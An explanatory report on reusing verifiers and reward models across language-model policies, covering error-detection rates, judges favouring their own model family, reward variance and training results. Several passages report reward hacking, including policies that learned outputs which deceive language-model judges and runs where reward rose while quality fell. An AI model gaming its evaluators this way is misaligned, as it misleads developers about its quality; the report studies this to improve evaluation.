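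A verifier may judge a different model's outputs less accurately because their style is unfamiliar. It learns what good answers look like from particular models, and LeVine and colleagues found, using translated summaries, that unfamiliar responses can lower accuracy. Policies also make different mistakes, so a verifier trained on outputs from a policy that makes arithmetic errors may have seen few answers that misread the question. As policies improve, their obvious mistakes tend to disappear first, which leaves wrong answers that are harder to recognise.

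### True positive and true negative rates

A verifier that accepts or rejects answers can go wrong in two ways. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a policy is right with probability a, then

share of accepted answers that are correct = a × TPR / [a × TPR + (1 − a) × (1 − TNR)].

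If a weak policy is right 40% of the time, and a verifier has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.9 and a true negative rate (TNR) of 0.8, then out of 100 answers the verifier accepts 36 of the 40 correct ones and 12 of the 60 wrong ones. So 36 of the 48 accepted answers, or 75%, are correct, which is 35 percentage points above the policy's own accuracy.

Now suppose a strong policy is right 80% of the time, and its subtler errors lower the verifier's TNR to 0.4. The verifier accepts 72 of the 80 correct answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so 86% of accepted answers are correct, a gain of only 6 points. Some of the decline in the gain was unavoidable because the strong policy left less room for improvement. With a TNR of 0.8, 95% of accepted answers would have been correct, so poorer error detection lowered that share by 9 points.

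The same formula is simpler in terms of odds:

odds of a correct answer after acceptance = odds before × TPR / (1 − TNR).

The verifier multiplies the odds by 4.5 for the weak policy and by 1.5 for the strong one. If the multiplier is 1, the verifier's verdicts contain no information.

### Subtler errors from stronger policies

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters which model wrote the answer being judged. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, then judged answers from all 15 models without seeing a reference answer. To compare the models fairly as answer writers, the researchers measured the true negative rate (TNR) on problems that every model had answered incorrectly at least once.

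Error detection fell sharply as the policies grew stronger. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Even if it had accepted every correct solution from Qwen3-32B, its acceptance would have multiplied the odds that a solution was correct by only 1.2, enough to raise accuracy from 80% to 83% among accepted solutions. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B are both from Alibaba's Qwen family, which may explain part of the drop but can't explain the whole pattern, because the true negative rate fell in all three subjects and for nearly every verifier. The true positive rate was mostly above 0.7 and rose slightly.

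Weak policies often contradicted themselves, which made their answers easy for the verifier to reject. Strong policies were more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from the mistake. When Zhou and colleagues had a separate language model look for surface errors, it found fewer in stronger policies' answers.

Harder problems lowered the true positive rate but had no consistent effect on the true negative rate. Verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and on hard problems their own answer was often wrong, so they rejected correct solutions. Developers should therefore check for false rejections when they move to harder problems and for false acceptances when they move to a stronger policy.

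A better verifier doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In mathematics, GPT-4o's advantage as a verifier over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B narrowed as the policies improved, and with strong policies neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about 10 points. Filtering helped weaker policies more. On 181 fairly easy problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered their answers and by 2.5 points afterwards. Across the full problem sets, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weak policy and a strong one.

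All 15 models are far behind current ones, but the pattern also appears among stronger models. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors more easily in the outputs of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than in those of the other two.

### Verifiers that worked on other policies

A verifier can still be useful to a policy much stronger than the one that supplied its training data. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to judge agents that act in several steps, for instance by shopping on a website or doing chores in a simulated house. The training data covered three such tasks and came only from attempts by a Llama agent of the same size. From many points in those attempts, they had the agent continue to the end several times and used the average result as the target score.

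The reward model then chose the best of five attempts on nine tasks, including the original three. The table compares the results with a single attempt in which the agent always chose its most probable output.

| Policy | Single attempt | Best of five | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 62.4 | 74.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.7 | 61.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.1 | 59.3 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7 | 43.5 | 6.8 |
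| AgentGen (a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B) | 38.6 | 44.4 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3 | 19.2 | 2.9 |

The 70-billion-parameter agent improved on all nine tasks. Its largest gains, 23.5 and 27.7 points, were on two of the tasks used to train the reward model. The target scores reflected the smaller agent's chances of success, which a stronger agent would exceed. But choosing the best attempt only requires ranking the attempts correctly.

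These gains grew with the strength of the policy, whereas Zhou and colleagues found the largest gains for weak and middling policies. The results may be compatible, because selection helps most when a policy both succeeds and fails often. The largest agent still had plenty of room to improve, and the smallest probably produced few good attempts to choose from.

One severe failure doesn't show in the averages. On a task that involves querying online tools, the reward model lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score from 80.0 to 48.3. It raised Llama-3-70B's score on the same task from 81.9 to 84.6, so the task alone can't explain the failure.

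Ordinary code can also serve as a reusable verifier. In *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), a language model writes a few short Python checks, studies the cases they get wrong and revises them. The researchers developed each set of checks on outputs from GPT-4.1, then applied it unchanged to outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They measured performance by F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both false acceptances and false rejections. Five models wrote checks for each benchmark, and the table shows the average across all five.

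| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 outputs | Gemini outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 68.2 | 74.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.6 | 58.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 54.9 | 52.5 |
| ComplexFuncBench (calling software functions) | 76.6 | 55.0 |

The checks transferred well on average for three of the four benchmarks, though individual sets varied. On ComplexFuncBench, all five sets did worse on Gemini's outputs, and the set GPT-5.4 wrote fell from 85.1 to 49.7. Several other sets, including some unrevised ones, also scored exactly 49.7. Checks that gave every output the same verdict could produce that score if nearly all of Gemini's outputs were right or nearly all were wrong. A few examples would then strongly affect the score, so the drop is weaker evidence of failed transfer than it appears.

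In the third example, *PromptPort*, Kotte (2026) had six open models extract details such as the camera and lens from descriptions of photographs. A program converted their output to a standard format, and a verifier with only 66 million parameters then estimated whether each detail was correct. The system used these estimates to combine the models' answers.

The system reached an F1 of 0.890 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the verifier was trained on outputs from all six models. F1 was 0.874 when Phi-3 and StableLM were left out of the training data, and 0.884 when Qwen and the larger Gemma model were left out. The second result is better evidence that the verifier can judge models it wasn't trained on, because the larger Gemma was the best single extractor, while Phi-3 and StableLM were poor enough that the system could mostly ignore their outputs. Both tests included outputs from the four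 models used in training, so neither measures performance on unfamiliar models alone. The numerical results cover only camera data.

### Preference for the same model family

A verifier may give answers from its own model family higher scores than they deserve, or it may overlook errors that the family tends to make. Inflated scores matter when a developer compares different policies or filters a pool of their answers. They matter less in best-of-N with one policy, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change the ranking, but overlooked errors are harmful in both cases.

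The extra credit a judge gives its own model family is hard to measure, because that family's answers may simply be better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) address this in *Who Judges Matters* by comparing how different judges treat the same family. They used judges and responses from Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models, with no model judging its own outputs. Qwen's responses received 54.4% support from the other three judges and 62.0% from the Qwen judge, a lift of 7.6 points. Llama had the smallest lift, 3.4 points, and Gemma the largest, 8.4.

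A simpler method would have compared the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for other families. That method would have put the bias at 16 points for Qwen and almost zero for Yi, mainly because Qwen wrote the strongest responses and Yi the weakest.

Much of the effect may be due to familiarity. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of a response from their own family. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. The average lift of 6.7 points exceeds eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of one AlpacaEval leaderboard. Position was a larger problem for these judges. Reversing the order of the two responses changed their choices in 55.4% of cases.

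Other studies suggest that such favouritism is common but far from universal:

- With human ratings as the measure of quality, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated both their own answers and those of their families. Llama 3 8B underrated its own.
- *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges. Eight favoured their own outputs, nine disfavoured them and three did neither.
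- *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found modest leniency towards the same family, which did not substantially change the comparison between models.
- *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family in a small check with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1.

Language models may favour model-written text in general more than they favour their own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and machine-written descriptions of products, films and research papers. The models preferred their own text by only 1.9 points more than expected, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. But all five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time.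 A model used as a judge may therefore be unfair to human writers even if it compares two language models fairly.

Scalar reward models have similar biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether five of them gave higher or lower scores to text typical of a particular language model. The correlations, positive or negative, averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

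In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared reward scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from anonymous models. Several reward models greatly overrated a preference-tuned version of Gemma 2. The other overrated models had been tuned similarly, so model family isn't the only cause of inflated scores.

When a reward model overrates one policy, a developer can shift that policy's scores by a constant so that its predicted win rate matches its win rate in human ratings. If people rate two policies equally but the reward model always scores the first 1.1 higher, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first a 75% chance of winning. Subtracting 1.1 from its scores restores the expected 50%. This correction doesn't change the reward model's weights, but it requires human ratings, which a new policy doesn't have. Zhu and colleagues used the corrected scores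 to retrain their reward models.

There is also direct evidence of shared blind spots. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models judge their own and one another's wrong answers about medical images, without showing which model had written each answer. After controlling for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that all six accepted their own errors more readily, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts half of other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

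Hiding the proposed answer was not enough to prevent this. When the models solved the problem again without seeing their wrong answer, they gave the same answer or a compatible one 79% of the time, so the verifier was repeating the mistake and not just favouring a familiar style.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that verifiers helped most with policies from other families and least with their own answers. The more a policy's solutions resembled the verifier's, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. The difference may also arise partly because strong reasoning models often check their work while solving a problem, which leaves less for a second check to find. It may also be partly because a strong verifier is paired with many weaker policies from other families, and their errors are easier to catch.

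### What transferable verifiers have in common

Verifiers seem to transfer better when they judge the substance of an answer. When Kotte gave the verifier only the extracted data, without the photograph's description, the system's F1 fell from 0.890 to 0.695. The appearance of an output evidently contained little information about its correctness. Xia and colleagues trained a version of their reward model without the agent's written thoughts, and its average score fell only from 61.5 to 61.1. This version still received the agent's actions and their results, which should vary less between policies than the wording of thoughts does.

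Removing differences in format also helps. PromptPort does this before its verifier reads an answer, and AutoPyVerifier has a language model extract the relevant fields for the Python checks. A developer could add a similar step to an existing verifier without changing its weights.

Specific checks leave less room for a shared bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found less favouritism on instruction-following criteria, which are easier to verify. Jin and colleagues had their models identify one visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then inspect the image for it without seeing either answer. This lowered the rate of false acceptances by 14.6 points compared with the best method that solved the problem afresh. The verifier and the policy were the same model, so a better procedure can remove some shared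 errors even without a different verifier.

A verifier doesn't need to come from the same line of models as the policy. In one of Malik and colleagues' experiments, reward models chose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B, a model built on Llama 3.1. A reward model built on Tulu itself led to an average score of 53.8, while two built on Meta's chat version of Llama, with the same preference data and settings, led to 55.7 and 56.4. Tulu and that chat model share a base, so the difference in lineage is modest. The ranking also reversed when the researchers used the reward models for reinforcement learning.

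Training on many policies also doesn't seem essential, since AgentRM learned from a single agent. None of these features guarantees that the verifier will keep up as policies improve, so a developer has to measure the TNR again for each new policy. This requires more labelling as wrong answers become rarer. If a policy is right 80% of the time, a sample of 400 answers contains only about 80 wrong ones, and a measured TNR of 0.4 would have a margin of error of nearly 11 percentage points. Collecting 400 wrong answers would mean labelling about 2,000 answers.

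## Training a different model with the same reward model

A reward model that works well for choosing among a new policy's answers may still work poorly for training that policy. Choosing depends only on the order of the scores and does not change the policy. Reinforcement learning also depends on the differences between scores, and each update changes the responses that the reward model scores next.

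### Reward variance and the speed of training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why the distances matter. They measure them by reward variance, which for one policy and one prompt x is

Var(x) = E[(r(x, y) − m(x))²],

where y is a response drawn from the policy and m(x) is the average score of the policy's responses to x. The same number is half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent responses. How sharply the reward model separates responses that the policy almost never writes makes hardly any difference.

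Suppose a policy has two equally likely answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Each score is 0.4 away from the average of 0.5, so the variance is 0.4², or 0.16. A second policy also has two equally likely answers, which the same reward model scores 0.12 and 0.10. Each score is now only 0.01 away from the average, so the variance is 0.0001. If the better answer has the higher score in both cases, the reward model is 100% accurate for both policies.

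Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on training time. For the average quality of the responses to rise by a fixed amount, training must last at least on the order of

(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average is over the training prompts and the variance is that of the starting policy's scores. In the example, the variances differ by a factor of 1,600, whose cube root is 11.7. Other terms being equal, the minimum time is therefore about 12 times longer for the second policy. The other terms include the size of the improvement, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy and the maximum length of a response.

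The proof starts from the slope that training follows. Policy gradient algorithms, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, change the weights in the direction that raises the average score fastest. Take a policy that gives its first answer with probability p, and let a single adjustable number, called a logit, control that probability. The slope is

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂),

which is 0.2 for the first policy in the example and 0.005 for the second. A gentle slope at the start wouldn't rule out fast training if the slope soon became steeper. Razin and colleagues show that it can't do so quickly, because low reward variance also makes the higher derivatives small, and these control how the slope changes. The weights barely move, so the policy barely changes by any measure of quality. In this two-answer case the slopes differ by a factor of 40, more than the 12 in the bound,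 because the bound has to hold for every language model that writes one token at a time.

Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, not on the gaps between their scores. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write. A reward model that ranks almost everything wrongly can still produce fast progress if it scores one good response far above the rest. The training time needed is then at most proportional to 1 divided by the starting policy's probability of writing that response.

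A third theorem shows that there are pairs of reward models, A and B, such that one group of policies learns quickly from A and arbitrarily slowly from B, while another group does the reverse. The construction uses two good responses. A gives a high score only to the first and B only to the second, and each gives every other response the same low score. Policies in the first group sometimes write the first good response and almost never the second. If a developer trains one of them with B, nearly all its responses earn the same score, so it has almost nothing to learn from. All the policies start with the same average quality, so the difference doesn't come from one group being more capable.

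Some algorithms, including the widely used GRPO, remove differences in scale. GRPO scores a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Given one of each answer, it would turn scores of 0.9 and 0.1 into +1 and −1, and would do the same to 0.12 and 0.10, so the second policy's handicap would disappear. But dividing by the standard deviation can't help when every response in the group has the same score, as would nearly always happen in the construction with two good responses. It also magnifies any random error in scores that are close together. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold for GRPO. Their theorems assume exact gradients, however, and the two that compare reward models assume a policy with a separate logit for every response.

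### Accuracy on other models' responses

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement to supply all the preference labels. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of two kinds of preference pairs, those containing the policy's own responses and those containing other models' responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale before measuring variance, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred.

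| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on other models' responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The squeezed version of ArmoRM led to much slower improvement than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the learned reward models worked better than ArmoRM, although ArmoRM defined what counted as quality. With longer training, quality levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell.

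The fifth row is closest to ordinary reuse because its reward model was trained only on other models' responses. Of the five learned models, it was the most accurate on such responses and the least accurate on the policy's own, and its reward variance was half that of the model in the first row. A developer choosing among the five by a benchmark of other models' responses would have picked it. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which a policy's score rises but the quality of its responses does not.

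After one pass through the prompts, the gain in quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. Its correlation with a simple average of variance and accuracy was higher, at 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation may not hold in general.

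A second experiment used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama policies. The reward model that improved quality most differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and its own score rose the most, but it was inaccurate and quality did not rise to match. Higher variance makes a policy change faster during training, but whether the change improves quality depends on the reward model's accuracy on that policy's responses.

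### Errors that matter for one policy and not another

A single accuracy figure also treats every mistake as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, looked at which mistakes affect training. In the simplest case they analyse, training changes the logit of a response y at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the policy's current probability of writing y and V is the average score of its responses. A wrong score for a response that the policy hardly ever writes has little effect, because π(y) is close to zero. Shang and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ only on sufficiently improbable responses, the policies trained on them stay close together for a given period. However, the probability that counts as sufficiently low shrinks exponentially as the period grows, so the guarantee is most useful for short runs. For reuse,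 this means that a mistake which did no harm to the old policy may do a great deal to a new one that often writes the response in question.

Some reward model mistakes even speed up training. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer worth 0.5 half the time, an excellent answer worth 1 in 1% of cases, and worthless answers worth 0 the rest of the time. The average score is 0.26. Each answer's logit changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average. The mediocre answer's logit therefore rises at 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, about 16 times as fast as the excellent answer's, which rises at 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074. Shang and colleagues prove that the policy can get stuck on mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.01, the excellent answer's rate increases to 0.0099,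 and the mediocre answer's logit falls.

The same mistake would prevent a weaker policy that never writes the excellent answer from learning anything. If the mediocre answer scored 0, all the policy's responses would earn the same reward, when it could otherwise have learned to give the mediocre answer every time. The effect of partial credit also depends on the policy. It helps a policy that can't yet solve a problem fully, but Shang and colleagues found that it can hold back one that is noticeably more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

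They also built versions of accuracy that weight each mistake by the harm it would do to a particular policy. For Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did. The correlation could still be weak, so a trial is still needed even with a measure designed around the policy.

### Best-of-16 and reinforcement learning

The largest comparison of selection and training comes from Malik and colleagues, who tested whether scores on RewardBench 2 predict how useful a reward model is. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an early version of the Tulu 3 model, on tasks in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following. Benchmark scores did predict performance for selection, with a correlation of 0.87. This fits a proof by Razin and colleagues that a perfectly accurate reward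 model is always optimal for this kind of selection, known as best-of-N.

The correlation depends partly on the policy. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger chat models, but so many of their 16 responses were correct that choosing among them revealed little about a reward model.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. The table shows seven of the 17 reward models. Its two right-hand columns average over different sets of tasks, so their scores are comparable only within a column.

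| Model the reward model started from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, three passes at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
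| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu with labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best at selection but barely improved the policy through training. One that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark raised the policy to 60.2. Very poor reward models made the policy worse, so accuracy matters up to a point. Beyond that point, benchmark scores did not predict how well the trained policy performed. Nine reward models that shared the policy's lineage and were trained on the Tulu preference data scored from 49.8 to 68.7 on the benchmark, yet the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

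Two mismatches accompanied the poor results. Reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model, led to scores about 3 to 6 points lower than those from comparable reward models that started from Tulu. This gap persisted when the researchers lowered the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Reward models that started from Tulu but learned only from the Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, led to scores about 1 to 3 points lower.

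The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among the starting policy's responses, so unfamiliarity with Tulu's responses can't easily explain the gap between lineages. More likely causes are how far apart these reward models scored responses, or responses that appeared only after training had begun to change the policy. Malik and colleagues did not test either explanation, and the prompts also differed between the two experiments.

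They advise using the data and training settings of a high-scoring reward model to train a new one from the policy's own lineage, instead of reusing the finished reward model. This keeps some of the savings from sharing, because the developer pays again for training and testing but can reuse the preference labels, which are often the largest expense.

The evidence for that advice is narrow. The experiment used one starting policy, and every reward model had the same tokenizer as the policy because PPO is hard to set up otherwise. The evidence for the lineage effect comes from three reward models that all started from one chat model. That chat model and Tulu also share a base, so the experiment did not test a reward model from a wholly different family.

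A reward model doesn't need to share a policy's lineage to improve it. Yin and colleagues used one reward model to improve both Qwen and Llama policies, so it can't have shared a lineage with both. Dou and colleagues used a single reward model to improve policies from three families, although all three had contributed to its pretraining data.

A reward model that shares a lineage with the policy won't necessarily improve it either. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues had nine leading reward models rank responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then used DPO to train a separate copy of that policy on each set of rankings. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes between the resulting models and some without this DPO training. The original policy had a rating of 1178. Training with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the policy, resulted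 in a rating of 1176, while InternLM2-7B-Reward, from another family, resulted in 1204. The larger InternLM2-20B-Reward resulted in 1173, and the largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, in 1172.

Among these nine, scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with the outcome. Frick and colleagues had picked models that were already near the top of that benchmark, where small differences in score may mean little. Accuracy on human votes was a better predictor, especially accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories, which correlated with the final ratings at up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training. Once the pairs are chosen, DPO uses only the order of the responses, so the experiment is informative about ranking errors but not very informative about reward variance.

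Benchmark scores for reward models can also fail to predict whether a policy will improve or collapse in training. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that score similarly on three benchmarks. A Qwen3-8B policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the same policy trained with RRM-32B deteriorated sharply across general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, so a developer who watched only the reward would not have noticed the deterioration.

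### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

Generative reward models that reason before they answer usually do better on benchmarks, so they are natural candidates for reuse. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether this advantage carries over to training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Reddit users' votes for short stories and used its preferences as the reference. The model agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate the reference. One set reasoned before giving a verdict, and the other gave only a verdict.

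The researchers trained the policies with online DPO. At each step, a policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the policy was updated to favour the winner. The researchers dropped pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. The pairs always came from the current policy, so the judges had to compare stories whose style changed during training.

On fixed pairs of human stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than the answer-only judges at every size. In training, the answer-only judges led to a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The average lead was 126 points on the Elo scale, which rates models by their wins and losses, and the 95% interval excluded zero in five of the eight settings. Four of the settings used 4-billion-parameter judges and varied only the policy.

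| Size of policy | Lead of the answer-only judge (Elo points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 135 points corresponds to winning about 69% of comparisons, and a lead of 302 to about 85%. A developer who tested the two judges on the smallest policy would have seen no clear difference, or even preferred the reasoning judge, and would then have got much worse results by using it for the largest. The best training length also varied with policy size. With the reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their peak when the run ended at about 460 steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the largest at around step 130.

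More training can make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a reasoning judge at several points during its training. Its accuracy rose from 79.2% at step 250 to 82.3% at step 300, but the policy trained with the step-250 version reached a higher rating. Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy, so a developer who expects to train stronger policies has some reason to start with a large judge.

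It is unclear how much any of this reflects better writing. A different judge, a much larger Qwen3 model, compared stories from two of the settings and preferred those from the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases. The 95% interval is about 42% to 63%, which neither confirms nor refutes the main result. Stories could also be rated highly despite being repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only side opened with the same line. One kind of judge was trained with supervised fine-tuning and the other with reinforcement learning, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. The main results also cover only creative writing.

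*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite ranking, with reasoning judges ahead of answer-only judges. The prompts covered general instructions, and the reference was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Policies trained with answer-only judges gained reward while their scores from the reference fell, whereas policies trained with reasoning judges scored highly. But the successful policies had learned to produce outputs that deceive language-model judges, so their scores overstate their quality. The reasoning judges also needed to learn from the reference model's reasoning, which Raychev and colleagues' judges did not have.

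In both studies, the judges that did better worked the same way as the reference judge. Raychev and colleagues' reference gave only verdicts, while the other study's reference, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned at length. Part of each result may be due to this similarity. Raychev and colleagues raise a related possibility, that their answer-only judges share the reference's underlying preferences. Human ratings of the final policies would settle the matter better than ratings from another learned judge. Both studies found that accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor guide to which judge to train with, but they reached different conclusions about which format is better.

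### A reward model adapted to one policy and used on another

In one experiment, adapting a reward model to one policy improved it for others. The opposite might be expected if a reward model works best when it has information about the policy. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) alternated between training a policy and its reward model, without new human labels. The initial policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the initial reward model was FsfairX-Llama3-RM, a scalar reward model from the same family.

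In the first step, the reward model ranks the policy's responses, and the policy is trained on the rankings with DPO. In the second, the old and new policies answer the same prompts, and the reward model learns to score the new policy's response above the old one's. These labels may be wrong, because the new policy was trained to score well under the reward model and may have got worse in other ways. To reduce such errors, Shi and colleagues discard a pair if the previous reward model scores the new response below the old one by more than one standard deviation of its scores for the old responses. They also mix in pairs labelled by the original reward model, so that the new one retains what it learned earlier.

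They then froze each version of the reward model and used it to train a different company's policy, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had not been used in the adaptation. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round of DPO.

| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 19.4 |
| Trained with the original reward model | 42.0 |
| Trained with the reward model after one adaptation | 45.5 |
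| Trained with the reward model after two adaptations | 46.8 |

Most of the improvement, 22.6 points, came from the original reward model, which was built for neither Mistral nor this experiment. Adaptation to the Llama policy added 4.8 points. The reward model may have learned something general about what makes responses better, as Shi and colleagues believe. It may also have adapted to the prompts, since both the adaptation and Mistral's training used UltraFeedback. A test on prompts from another source would help distinguish these explanations.

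The result is compatible with the failures in PPO because a single round of DPO changes a policy less than a long reinforcement learning run and doesn't depend on the distances between scores in the same way. Mistral also had more room to improve because it started from a low win rate. Still, the result shows that a change of model family is not enough reason to reject a reward model, and that a reward model fitted to one policy can still work for another.

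### What to measure before a training run

The easiest check requires no human labels. The developer takes, say, 200 of the prompts intended for training, samples eight responses to each from the starting policy, and scores all 1,600 with the reward model. The variance of the eight scores, averaged over the prompts, estimates the reward variance. To compare reward models with different scales, the developer can divide each model's estimate by the average variance of its scores on a common set of responses, written by models that range from weak to strong. A ratio of 0.05 would mean that the reward model separates the policy's responses far less than it separates responses from weak and strong models. The developer should also count the prompts on which all eight responses get almost the same score, because the average variance can be high even when half the prompts have almost none.

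Some of the variance may be noise, because a generative reward model can give the same response different scores on different attempts. Scoring a few hundred responses several times each would measure this noise. If the variance is 0.04 across responses and 0.03 across repeated scores of the same response, only about 0.01 reflects differences between the responses. Averaging four scores per response would cut the noise to under 0.01 without reducing the variance that comes from those differences.

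The next step is to label pairs of the starting policy's own responses. The labels show whether the variance in reward comes from scoring better responses higher, and the policy's most common responses appear often in the sample, as they will in training. A developer can reuse the local sample of 400 pairs collected to measure accuracy, as long as it uses the training prompts. Frick and colleagues' results suggest checking the weakest category as well as the average, but an apparent weakness in a small category needs more labels before anyone acts on it.

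These measurements can rule out unsuitable reward models, but they can't reliably pick the best of those that remain. To choose among those, the developer needs a short trial run with each of two or three candidates, using the intended policy and algorithm. The resulting policies should be compared by people or, failing that, by a judge from a different family that took no part in training. Raychev and colleagues' check shows that 80 comparisons are too few to separate closely matched policies. Around 400 would bring the margin of error down to 5 points.

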